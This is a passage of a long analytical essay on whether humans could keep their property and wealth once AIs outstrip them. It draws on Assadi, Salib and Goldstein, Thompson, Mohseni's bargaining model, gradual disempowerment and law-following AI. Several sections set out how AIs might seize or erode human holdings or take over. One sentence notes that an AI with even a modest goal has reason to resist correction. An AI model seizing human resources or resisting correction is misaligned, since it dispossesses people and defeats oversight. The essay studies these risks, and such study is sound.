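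The ice-cream seller lives under laws that human voters can enforce against Amazon, so his safety is weak evidence about what Amazon would do if it were stronger than the state.

Filan then gave a harder example to answer, arguing that if the fear of being next were powerful, people who expect superhuman AI should avoid killing animals for food, to set a better precedent. On AXRP, Assadi replied that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs would know from the start that more advanced models were coming. He also said that animals do not respect one another's lives, so they are not part of any system of mutual restraint. Filan answered that people who work on AI risk have certainly thought about it, and most of them still eat meat.

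This is only Filan's impression, but most people who face roughly the incentive that Assadi describes seem to ignore it. In their defence, what one person eats for dinner has almost no effect on how an AI will behave in 2070. A large seizure of human property would be much more conspicuous, so an AI considering one might take the precedent it would set more seriously.

Filan also worried that a single breach could set off others. If each of a hundred AIs independently has a 0.5% chance of trying to take human property, the chance that at least one tries is about 39%. Once one has tried, the others have less reason to hold back, because the system they were protecting is already damaged. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, and hoped that AIs would police one another to prevent it.

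### Alaska, Russia and Tasmania

Property in Alaska not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. Assadi asks why the other 49 states don't amend the constitution, take this property and share it out, giving each of their residents about $3,000. Alaskans could not win a war to prevent this. He accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the main reason they don't do it is that nobody would trust American property rights afterwards.

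Filan thought Alaska was too easy a case. Alaskans own guns and would fight back, and people in Ohio are in much the same position as Alaskans, so if 49 states could rob Alaska, 48 could then rob Ohio. People in Ohio don't resemble a retired species in this way. The example shows that owners can be safe without being strong, but not how safe they would be if the stronger side saw them as a different kind of thing.

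Assadi cites War Communism, Bolshevik economic policy from 1918 to 1921, to show what happens when property is insecure. On AXRP he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, though other estimates of the industrial decline are lower. Urban wages fell by about two-thirds, and Moscow and Petrograd lost nearly 60% of their people.

The policy's effects, like those of the abolition of inheritance in the same years, are hard to separate from the effects of the civil war. The policy also took from the people who did the work, and they could respond by producing less. If AIs took Rosie's farmland, the AIs already farming it could continue, and the harvest would be the same. Output would fall only if working AIs began to fear for their own property, and the example was supposed to prove that they would.

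Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case in which people benefited from taking everything. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. By his account, its small population gradually lost most of its technology, perhaps even the ability to make fire, though scholars dispute this. British settlers arrived at the start of the nineteenth century. They killed many Tasmanians in a scattered war and removed the survivors to a smaller island, where most died. Descendants of the original Tasmanians still live in the state.

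He thinks humans and AIs would differ from this case in two ways. The gap in ability between the British and the Tasmanians was already enormous when they met, and the two peoples had never shared a legal system. AIs would join human economies while the gap was still small. Filan observed that the gap between humans and AIs will presumably become enormous too at some point, and Assadi agreed. The outcome then depends on whether a legal system that AIs joined when they needed humans would survive once they no longer did.

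The Cherokee are a more worrying precedent, because they did come to share some institutions with the people who robbed them. Assadi describes how they took up modern farming under a policy associated with Thomas Jefferson, who expected that they would then need much less land. They made treaties with the federal government and set up a government similar to the American one. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration sent the Cherokee to Oklahoma. Assadi considers this irrational, because it gave other tribes good reason to distrust American promises and made later wars more expensive. He may be right, but the Cherokee still lost their land. Assadi also accepts that Jefferson's plan, which would have taken most of that land through partly forced sales, was in the economic interest of the United States.

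Assadi makes one large exception to his argument, for a single AI that quickly becomes stronger than the rest of the world. Such an AI would have no equals to fear and no need for anyone's trust. In January 2026 he put the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5% to 10%. On AXRP he gave a similar figure for the chance of human extinction or enslavement if the world follows his advice, and about twice that if it does not. These figures are guesses, and they imply that property rights would remove only about half the danger.

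### Protection through trade

A different case for AI property rights relies on AIs wanting to deal with humans. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from current law, under which companies own their AIs and may switch off or rewrite any that pursue the wrong goals. An AI with goals of its own has reason to resist, and humans have reason to strike before it does. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked.

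A legal promise not to switch AIs off would not solve the problem. Humans could not credibly commit to keeping it as AIs became more capable, and AIs would gain only what their owners lost. A treaty in which each side agreed not to destroy the other would be no better, since a side that had been destroyed could not sue. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AIs to have the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. Each deal would leave both sides slightly better off, and the prospect of billions more deals would make peace more valuable to them than victory.

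They expect humans to have something to sell for longer than most people think, because of comparative advantage. In a hypothetical example, an AI can use an hour of computing time to produce £1,000 worth of chip designs or to clean ten rooms, so each room it cleans costs it £100 in lost designs. A person who cleans one room an hour is ten times slower, but the AI still gains by paying her anything less than £100 per room.

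The gain disappears if the AI can take the resources that keep her alive. Suppose the land and power she uses in an hour could run the AI for ten minutes. The AI could clean the room itself in six minutes and spend the other four designing chips. Mohseni notes that the economics writer Noah Smith, who is optimistic about human jobs, makes an exception for much the same situation.

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power. They accept that a much stronger AI might need nothing from humans and face no risk in destroying them. Rosie owns land that an AI may want, but an AI that can take the land doesn't need to buy it. Once humans produce nothing, Salib and Goldstein's argument can at most explain how AIs became part of a common legal system.

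### Three restraints on a stronger AI

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks what would restrain an AI that no government could punish and that does not care about human welfare. In his example, the AI's goal is to make paperclips, and it needs zinc, which humans own and produce.

If several such AIs each control a territory, people can move some of their production from one territory to another. The local AI then takes less than it could, because it would rather take a share of what people produce for years than seize everything once and have them leave.

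If one AI rules everywhere and nobody can leave, it still has a reason to tax people lightly enough that they keep producing. Let S be what it gets by taking everything in the first year, s what it gets in each later year from people who have stopped trying, and T what it gets each year from a moderate tax. With a discount factor of δ, it prefers the tax when:

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 10, s is 2 and T is 6, the discount factor has to be at least 0.5. Thompson expects AIs to be more patient than that, because they have no natural lifespan.

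Even an AI with only one chance to take zinc could have a reason to pay for it instead. It can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, and people could produce only enough for themselves until it paid them in advance for more.

All three restraints depend on what people will produce in the future. Rosie will produce nothing, so an AI that spares her has no later output to tax. T and s are then both zero, and the condition becomes δ × S ≥ S, which fails for any discount factor below 1. She cannot demand payment in advance either, because she has no work to withhold. She might move her shares to a rival AI that would look after them for a fee, but that AI would have to prefer the fee to the shares.

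Even when the restraints work, they protect production better than ownership. Thompson's ruler taxes as much as it likes and gives nothing in return. Thompson argues that, by the same reasoning, an AI that enslaved people would feed and educate them because healthy slaves produce more.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI, which is closer to Rosie's case. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, though it might do great harm by accident, for example through pollution. He suggests humans might pay it to stop, but if it wants nothing humans own, it is hard to see what they could pay it with.

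### What humans can get by bargaining

An AI could live peacefully with humans and still leave them much poorer than they were before it existed. Mohseni built a model to find out when a peaceful deal would leave humans at least as well off as before. The model treats AIs as if they pursue goals, without any claim about what goes on inside them.

All resources add up to 1. Humans get a share x, and the AI gets the rest. Human welfare is:

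1 − e^(−s × x)

Here s measures how much people can get out of each unit of resources. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive for people, s is 10, and a tenth of all resources is enough to give them the same welfare as before.

The AI's capability is how much it produces towards its own goal from each unit of resources when humans help it. Its independence is the fraction of that output, from 0 to 1, that it could produce without them. The table shows the choice facing an AI that has a capability of 100 and does not care about humans, assuming that a tenth of all resources is also enough to keep people working.

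| AI's independence | Output if it keeps everything and works alone | Output if it leaves humans a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 90 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 90 |
| 1 | 100 | 90 |

The AI gains from the deal only if its independence is below 0.9. Capability doesn't affect this limit, because multiplying every output by ten leaves the comparison unchanged. A very powerful AI that can't run its own chip factories still has to pay for human help, while a weaker one that can do everything itself does not.

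A deal that both sides would accept may still be bad for humans. Suppose people would keep working for a twentieth of all resources, which would give them welfare of about 0.39, well below their old 0.63. They would accept this if they would get only 0.32 after a breakdown, and an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer no more. Mohseni tested more than 16,000 combinations of assumptions. A deal that restored old welfare was possible in 62% of them, but bargaining produced one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not forecasts.

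The humans an AI needs will also do better than the rest. If several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control the computing that AIs depend on. They remain better off than before until the AI's independence reaches about 0.92, even if it cares nothing for them. Everyone else needs the AI to care a good deal about humans to remain better off, even when its independence is only 0.5.

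Rosie supplies nothing, so she belongs in the last row of the table, where the AI loses 10 by leaving humans a tenth. An AI that doesn't care about humans would accept that loss only if it would lose more in a conflict. Humans would need to be able to destroy more than a tenth of everything it could produce, and a fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller share of the AI's output as that output grows.

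We can put Assadi's argument in the same terms. The damage that seizure does to the AIs' own property rights could restrain them, even without the threat of human sabotage. Unlike the damage from a bomb set by humans, this loss would grow as AIs became richer. But if humans hold a tenth of all resources and AIs the rest, a model with a 50% chance of obsolescence would be deterred only if it expected seizure to raise its risk of ruin by more than 22 percentage points. That is a large increase to expect from one precedent. Humans would be safer with a hundredth of all resources, if they could live well on it, because AIs would gain less by seizing it.

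### How much an AI would have to care

If no threat protects humans, the AI has to care about them. In Mohseni's model, alignment is the weight that an AI gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1, with the remaining weight on its own goal. At full independence, leaving humans a tenth costs an AI with a capability of 10 one unit of output, and gives humans 0.63 of welfare. The AI is better off for doing this only if:

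alignment × 0.63 > (1 − alignment) × 1

That requires an alignment of at least 0.61. With a capability of 100, the same tenth means a loss of ten units for the AI, and the required alignment rises to 0.94. With a capability of 1,000, it is 0.99. These figures are minimums, and if the AI has all the bargaining power, the required alignment rises to 0.73 at a capability of 10 and 0.96 at 100.

The numbers depend on the units in which Mohseni measures welfare and output, so nobody could test whether a real AI scores 0.94. The important result is that the requirement climbs towards 1. This depends on his assumption that the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that each extra unit of resources becomes more valuable to the AI as it grows more capable.

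Mohseni concedes that the assumption could be false. An AI that wanted to run one very good hospital would soon have all the land it could use, and it would lose almost nothing by sparing Rosie's farm. When he ran his tests again with a goal whose value did not grow with capability, no case required near-perfect alignment. He also accepts that an AI which can get all it wants without touching human property could leave people alone, in which case they would keep what they had before. But people who care about being able to correct the AI, as well as about what they consume, would still need it to care about them to some extent, because an AI with even a modest goal has a reason to resist correction.

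Growth helps for a similar reason. If people needed only a hundredth of all resources by the time capability reached 100, the minimum alignment would still be 0.61. But people need physical space, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far, while an AI with an open-ended goal can use whatever is left.

### Who would enforce the law

An AI that cares about humans and leaves them a tenth of its resources will grow more slowly than one that keeps everything, unless somebody punishes the second AI. Mohseni calculates that, to offset this disadvantage, the expected punishment must be at least as large as the share left to humans. In this example, a court that takes half the resources of every AI it catches keeping everything would have to catch at least one in five.

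The police in such an economy would probably be AIs too. Suppose they would catch half of all offenders if every AI were honest, and that this rate falls in proportion to the share of AIs that are honest. Offenders would then die out if they started at less than 60% of AIs. Above that level, too few honest AIs would be left to catch them, and offenders would displace the rest.

This is the basis of Mohseni's reply to Hanson. He agrees that a law that still bound AIs after humans had lost all their power would protect people like Rosie, but somebody would have to enforce it. If the enforcer is another AI, people are safe only if that AI cares about them. If the law works because developers have built obedience into each AI, that is a kind of alignment. If AIs remain tools, everything depends on how the people who control them treat everyone else. In each case, he argues, people who rely on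 law still depend on the enforcer's values. He argues similarly against Salib and Goldstein that the gains from trade supporting their contracts disappear as AIs stop needing humans.

The reply is strong, but it passes over the possibility that Assadi relies on, which is that an AI might enforce the law for humans because it wants the same law to protect itself, much as Tom's neighbours support courts that they may need one day. Such an AI need not care about Rosie, but for as long as she owned anything, it would have to believe that it couldn't safely leave her out. Mohseni suggests making binding agreements while humans can still halt the development of more independent AIs, because later terms will reflect the AIs' greater bargaining power. Even a well-enforced ban on seizure would leave AI trustees and lawmakers with lawful ways to reduce what Rosie owns.

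## Whether human holdings would keep their value under AI-run institutions

Suppose that by 2070 AIs run the banks, the tax office and most of the courts. They enforce property law strictly, and nobody has seized any property. Rosie has sold her farmland and owns £2 million in shares. Her shares could still become worthless, because her legal right to them does not guarantee what they will buy.

### Getting poorer without being robbed

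Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AIs could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials even while the overall economy boomed. Other things might get cheaper at the same time, so that people had endless entertainment but struggled to pay for heating.

Suppose Rosie's household spends £60,000 in the first year. Half goes on things that use a lot of land and energy, such as rent, heating and food, and their cost rises by 8% a year. The other half goes on everything else, and those prices stay the same. Her shares return 5% a year, and she sells some whenever her income doesn't cover the household's spending.

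| Years after 2070 | Next year's land and energy bill | Rosie's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £30,000 | £2.00 million |
| 10 | £64,800 | £2.35 million |
| 20 | £139,800 | £2.31 million |
| 30 | £301,900 | £0.91 million |

For 15 years she gets richer, and she may not notice anything wrong. Her money runs out in the 33rd year. Let W be her wealth, r the return on it, L the first year's land and energy bill, g the rate at which that bill grows, and C her other spending. Her money lasts for ever if r is greater than g and:

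W ≥ L / (r − g) + C / r

If her shares returned 10%, she would need £1.5 million for land and energy and £0.3 million for everything else, so her £2 million would be enough. If they returned 5%, no fortune would last for ever.

Buying a house would protect Rosie from rising rents but expose her to taxes on land. Suppose the owner of a data centre would pay £50,000 a year to rent her plot, and the government takes 80% of the rent land could earn. Rosie would owe £40,000 a year on land that earns her nothing, while the data centre's owner could pay that tax out of revenue. Governments have good reasons to like this tax. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that it neither reduces the amount of land nor drives it abroad.

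Dilution is harder to see. If a company with a million shares gives another million to its AI managers as pay, Rosie's stake halves. Her share of the economy could also shrink without any change in the companies she owns, if most growth happens in new firms she can't invest in. The blogger Beren makes this argument in *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. If AIs capture 1% of the value in each round of growth and reinvest it, humans own about 37% of the economy after 100 rounds. Beren thinks existing owners probably keep less than half of the value in each round today. If humans kept half, they would own less than 0.1% of the economy after ten rounds.

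The calculation leaves out anything that flows back to people, such as through taxes. A smaller share can also be worth more if the economy grows fast enough. If the economy doubled in each round and humans lost 1% of their share, their wealth would still grow by 98% per round. Beren expects most people to live better during this period than they do now. The falling share would hurt them mainly when they had to bid against AIs for something scarce, such as land.

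New rules could have the same effect. A law that reserved cheap electricity for customers using more than a megawatt would raise almost every human's bill without mentioning humans. Rosie might still have a vote, but Kulveit and colleagues suggest that politicians could come to rely on AIs to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means.

### Governments that no longer need people

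Lawmakers could prevent most of these losses by exempting homes from land tax, say, or guaranteeing every household some electricity. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would keep doing so:

1. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy.
2. They also serve people because they need their work, their taxes and their cooperation.
3. AI could remove that need.
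4. People would then also have less money to spend and less political influence.
5. Governments and markets would therefore gradually stop serving them.

Human holdings could lose their value without any AI planning it. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may automate its army because its rivals have. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, so nobody has seen what happens to people in a modern economy when their work isn't needed.

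The nearest evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments rely largely on income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less accountable to them. Norway is an exception, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But the Norwegian government still needs its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials.

A basic income would help people whose savings had run out, but it would also make them more dependent on the state. Officials would control their income while needing nothing from them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that using the state to solve the economic problem makes it more important, and harder, to ensure that the state serves people's interests.

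*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios like this one, identifies uninterrupted AI progress as a shared assumption. If progress stalled while governments still needed many people, much of the pressure would stop growing.

### The view that owners would grow rich

Trammell and Patel assume the same loss of work but conclude that owners of capital (everything productive except labour) would do much better. In the past, as rich people accumulated machines, each additional machine earned less because a worker can use only so many tools at once, and wages rose. Robots that can do every job would stay useful however many there were, so nearly all income would go to their owners.

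Unless governments redistributed this wealth, the people who were richest at the start, or their heirs, would eventually own almost everything. Those who saved most and invested for the long run would gain the most. Inheritance would matter more than it does now because nobody could catch up by working, and an heir who squandered the family fortune could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to use trusts that stop their descendants from spending quickly.

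Many homeowners would gain little. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property and own about 1% of shares. An ordinary house does not help make robots or electricity, and much of its value comes from being near other people. The price of a typical American home would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Trammell and Patel also give some reason to doubt that Rosie would run out of money soon. They expect returns on capital many times higher than 5%. Owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of the world's income, and that share may stay low for a long time. But Trammell and Patel think the share will presumably approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. Rosie's example fits that later period better.

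In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that their conclusion follows from their premises but objects that they leave several important ones unstated. The table lists the main disagreements.

| Question | Trammell and Patel | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Who will own new capital? | Humans, especially the richest | Increasingly AIs |
| Can owners invest well? | Yes, by paying for the best AI advice | Only if the AIs that know most serve them |
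| Can voters keep control of the state? | Probably, with effort | Probably not, once the state stops needing them |
| Will courts uphold claims of any size? | They assume so | Unlikely |

The model's omissions make Trammell and Patel's essay a poor forecast of what Rosie's shares will be worth. They don't refute the essay, because Trammell and Patel say they are working out what follows from a particular model.

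Beren cites Europe's aristocrats, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but within two centuries lost their dominance to people who built factories and railways. Some readers replied that many noble families are still rich, and others that this counts only the families that kept their wealth. Strict settlements may have made matters worse for some English families, because they made it hard to sell land and invest elsewhere until Parliament relaxed the rules in 1882. A trust that tied Rosie to the companies of 2026 could do similar damage.

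Mowshowitz also raises a problem for Assadi's proposal to give AIs property rights. AIs will find it hard to do business if they cannot own anything, but if they can, he expects them to end up with all the capital, even if they never rob anyone. So giving AIs these rights could make Rosie's property safer but shrink her share of the economy.

Trammell and Patel argue that even if nobody needed people's work, people might keep political power because they could do great damage, for instance with engineered viruses. Kulveit replied that such weapons mostly endanger other people, and that a state run by machines would have less to fear. It would also have a motive to confine a population that might use them. This seriously weakens the case that democracy would last, since threats that frighten human voters may not influence the AIs that run the state.

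### An AI trustee and a human beneficiary

Rosie might not need to understand this economy if a trustee managed her money. An AI trustee could vote her shares and move her savings into new industries, and it could owe her the same duty of loyalty that Mr Shah owed her when she was a child.

English law does not currently allow an AI to be a trustee. Lloyd Brown (2025), in *AI and trusteeship*, explains that an AI is not a legal person, so it cannot be held responsible as a trustee must be. Human trustees may use AI for tasks such as keeping records, but they remain liable for the decisions. Brown also thinks that trusteeship requires a human conscience and judgement. In one of his examples, a widow was due 46/80 of the shares in a company that owned a hotel, and five other people were due the rest. Handing over her shares would have given her heir a controlling stake, worth more than 46/80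 of the company's value, so the court had the shares sold instead.

An AI could work that out now. Brown's point about legal personality is stronger, but Parliament could change the law, and companies already act as trustees without a conscience of their own. Brown discusses the judge Anselmo Reyes, who thinks AIs could become acceptable trustees with human "protectors" to assist them.

In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks (2026) proposes that the company deploying an AI should owe the duty of loyalty, within the scope of what the AI has taken on. The company could not escape this duty through standard terms of service. Marks thinks courts could adopt these rules without new legislation.

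Rosie would still have to find out that something was wrong. Suppose her trustee overpays a supplier that belongs to the same company, costing her 1% of her wealth a year. She would see only that her shares had returned 4% instead of 5%, but in the earlier example her money would run out about four years sooner. Family Wealth Report, a trade publication, warns that human review becomes a "legal fiction" when an AI makes decisions too fast for anyone to check. She could hire another AI to audit the first, but it might miss the same things if both were copies of one model.

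As an adult, she could sue in her own name, and under Marks's approach there would be a company to pay her. This matters because making a trustee give up its profits deters only someone who wants to keep them, and an AI might have no use for the money. But a badly drafted trust might excuse the trustee from liability, and she would probably need an AI lawyer to argue her case before an AI judge.

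If Rosie won, the judge could replace the trustee. The trust could also give that power to a protector, perhaps a friend or a charity, who would need independent advice to use it well. Either way, the new trustee might come from the same developer. Rosie's best protection would be several competing developers and a court that did not depend on any of them, though Mohseni's argument about enforcers implies that she would still have to rely on the court.

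### AIs that have to obey the law

It would help a beneficiary if her AI trustee refused to cheat her even when nobody could catch it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers design AIs to refuse illegal orders, especially when they do government work. It contrasts these AIs with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would not benefit the person it serves.

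O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AIs have legal duties without needing any rights. They compare this to a knife that could sense it was about to be used in a murder and retract its blade, and they think the law could reasonably require the knife to do so. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an assessment of the proposal, traces it to the law of agency, under which a person who works for someone else must still obey the law.

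A law-following trustee would not breach its trust by overpaying its sister company. However, a law-following tax collector would charge Rosie the full £40,000 on her plot, and a law-following court would evict her if she couldn't pay. O'Keefe and colleagues want AIs to obey constitutional law too, which could help her if the government tried to take her property without compensation, as it did in *Hodel v. Irving*. But American courts do not normally treat an ordinary tax as that kind of taking.

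*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the related problem that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. Lawmakers did not write most existing laws with billions of AI agents in mind. One person bidding for a neighbour's farm does no harm, but a million AIs bidding for every farm in the county could price out everyone who lives there.

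### Binding law or the dead hand

People could try to settle these matters in advance, through constitutions, treaties and trusts that guarantee humans a share of the economy. *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson, 2016) explains why such plans often fail. Hanson compares them to trying to affect someone miles down a river, where small disturbances tend to die out along the way. One of the more direct methods he suggests is saving money and entrusting it to a lasting organisation. He also warns that people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

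Much of Hanson's essay concerns "ems", computer copies of individual human brains. He imagined that most would run about a thousand times faster than a person and later retire to a slower life. Retired ems would fear wars and revolutions as much as humans did, so the two groups would be natural allies, much as other creditors were natural allies of London's orphans.

Hanson expected ems to arrive long before other kinds of AI could do nearly every job, which he thought might take two to four centuries. AI has since advanced much faster than he expected, and nobody has made an em. He thought a direct change from humans to other AIs would be more jarring and more likely to replace existing institutions wholesale. But the change may be gentler than he feared, because current AIs learned largely from human writing and can already read human laws.

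To an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, a human arrangement such as a trust could still seem a thousand years old after one year. If such AIs adopted England's 125-year limit on trusts but counted the years at their own speed, a new trust would expire in about 46 days.

Later AIs could borrow Jefferson's argument and say that nobody now doing the work had agreed to the old terms. Rosie could answer that she is alive and still wants her trust enforced, so honouring it does not mean obeying the dead. Her answer would be weaker if she were defending a permanent share of the economy that people now dead had granted to all future humans. AIs might treat that share like an outdated charity and keep only its broad purpose. If they decided the purpose was to keep people comfortable, they could pay Rosie £60,000 a year and use the rest for something else.

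Some lawyers have suggested a more active kind of dead-hand control. *Once Removed* (2025), a podcast from the law firm McGuireWoods, describes an AI that learns a person's wishes and helps run her trust after she dies. Margaret could have left one to decide when Rosie should get her money. It could respond to events Margaret never foresaw, but its decisions would be guesses about what she would have thought. It could also go on making them for centuries, which might give later lawmakers more reason to shut it down.

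### Heirs grow up

In a separate essay, Patel compares humans in an AI economy to retired people today. An American with a six-figure income pays about a fifth of it in tax to support the old, mostly because paying is easier than moving away or breaking the law. Patel thinks AIs that don't love humans could support them for the same reason.

But American taxpayers have parents, and most expect to grow old themselves. Similarly, a judge who enforces wills may want a court to carry out her own one day, and she may have a granddaughter like Rosie. An AI judge would have no human relatives and would never be a human child or pensioner. It might fear becoming obsolete, as Assadi argues, or want to leave property to a successor, but rules that protected only AIs would be enough for either purpose.

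Heirs also tend to become less vulnerable as they grow up. The king's wards came of age, and some of them sat in the Parliaments that argued over wardship. When Rosie was six, anyone tempted to steal from her trust had to consider that she could sue in twelve years. In 2070 she is already an adult, and if AIs continue to improve, she will only become less able to check what they do with her money.
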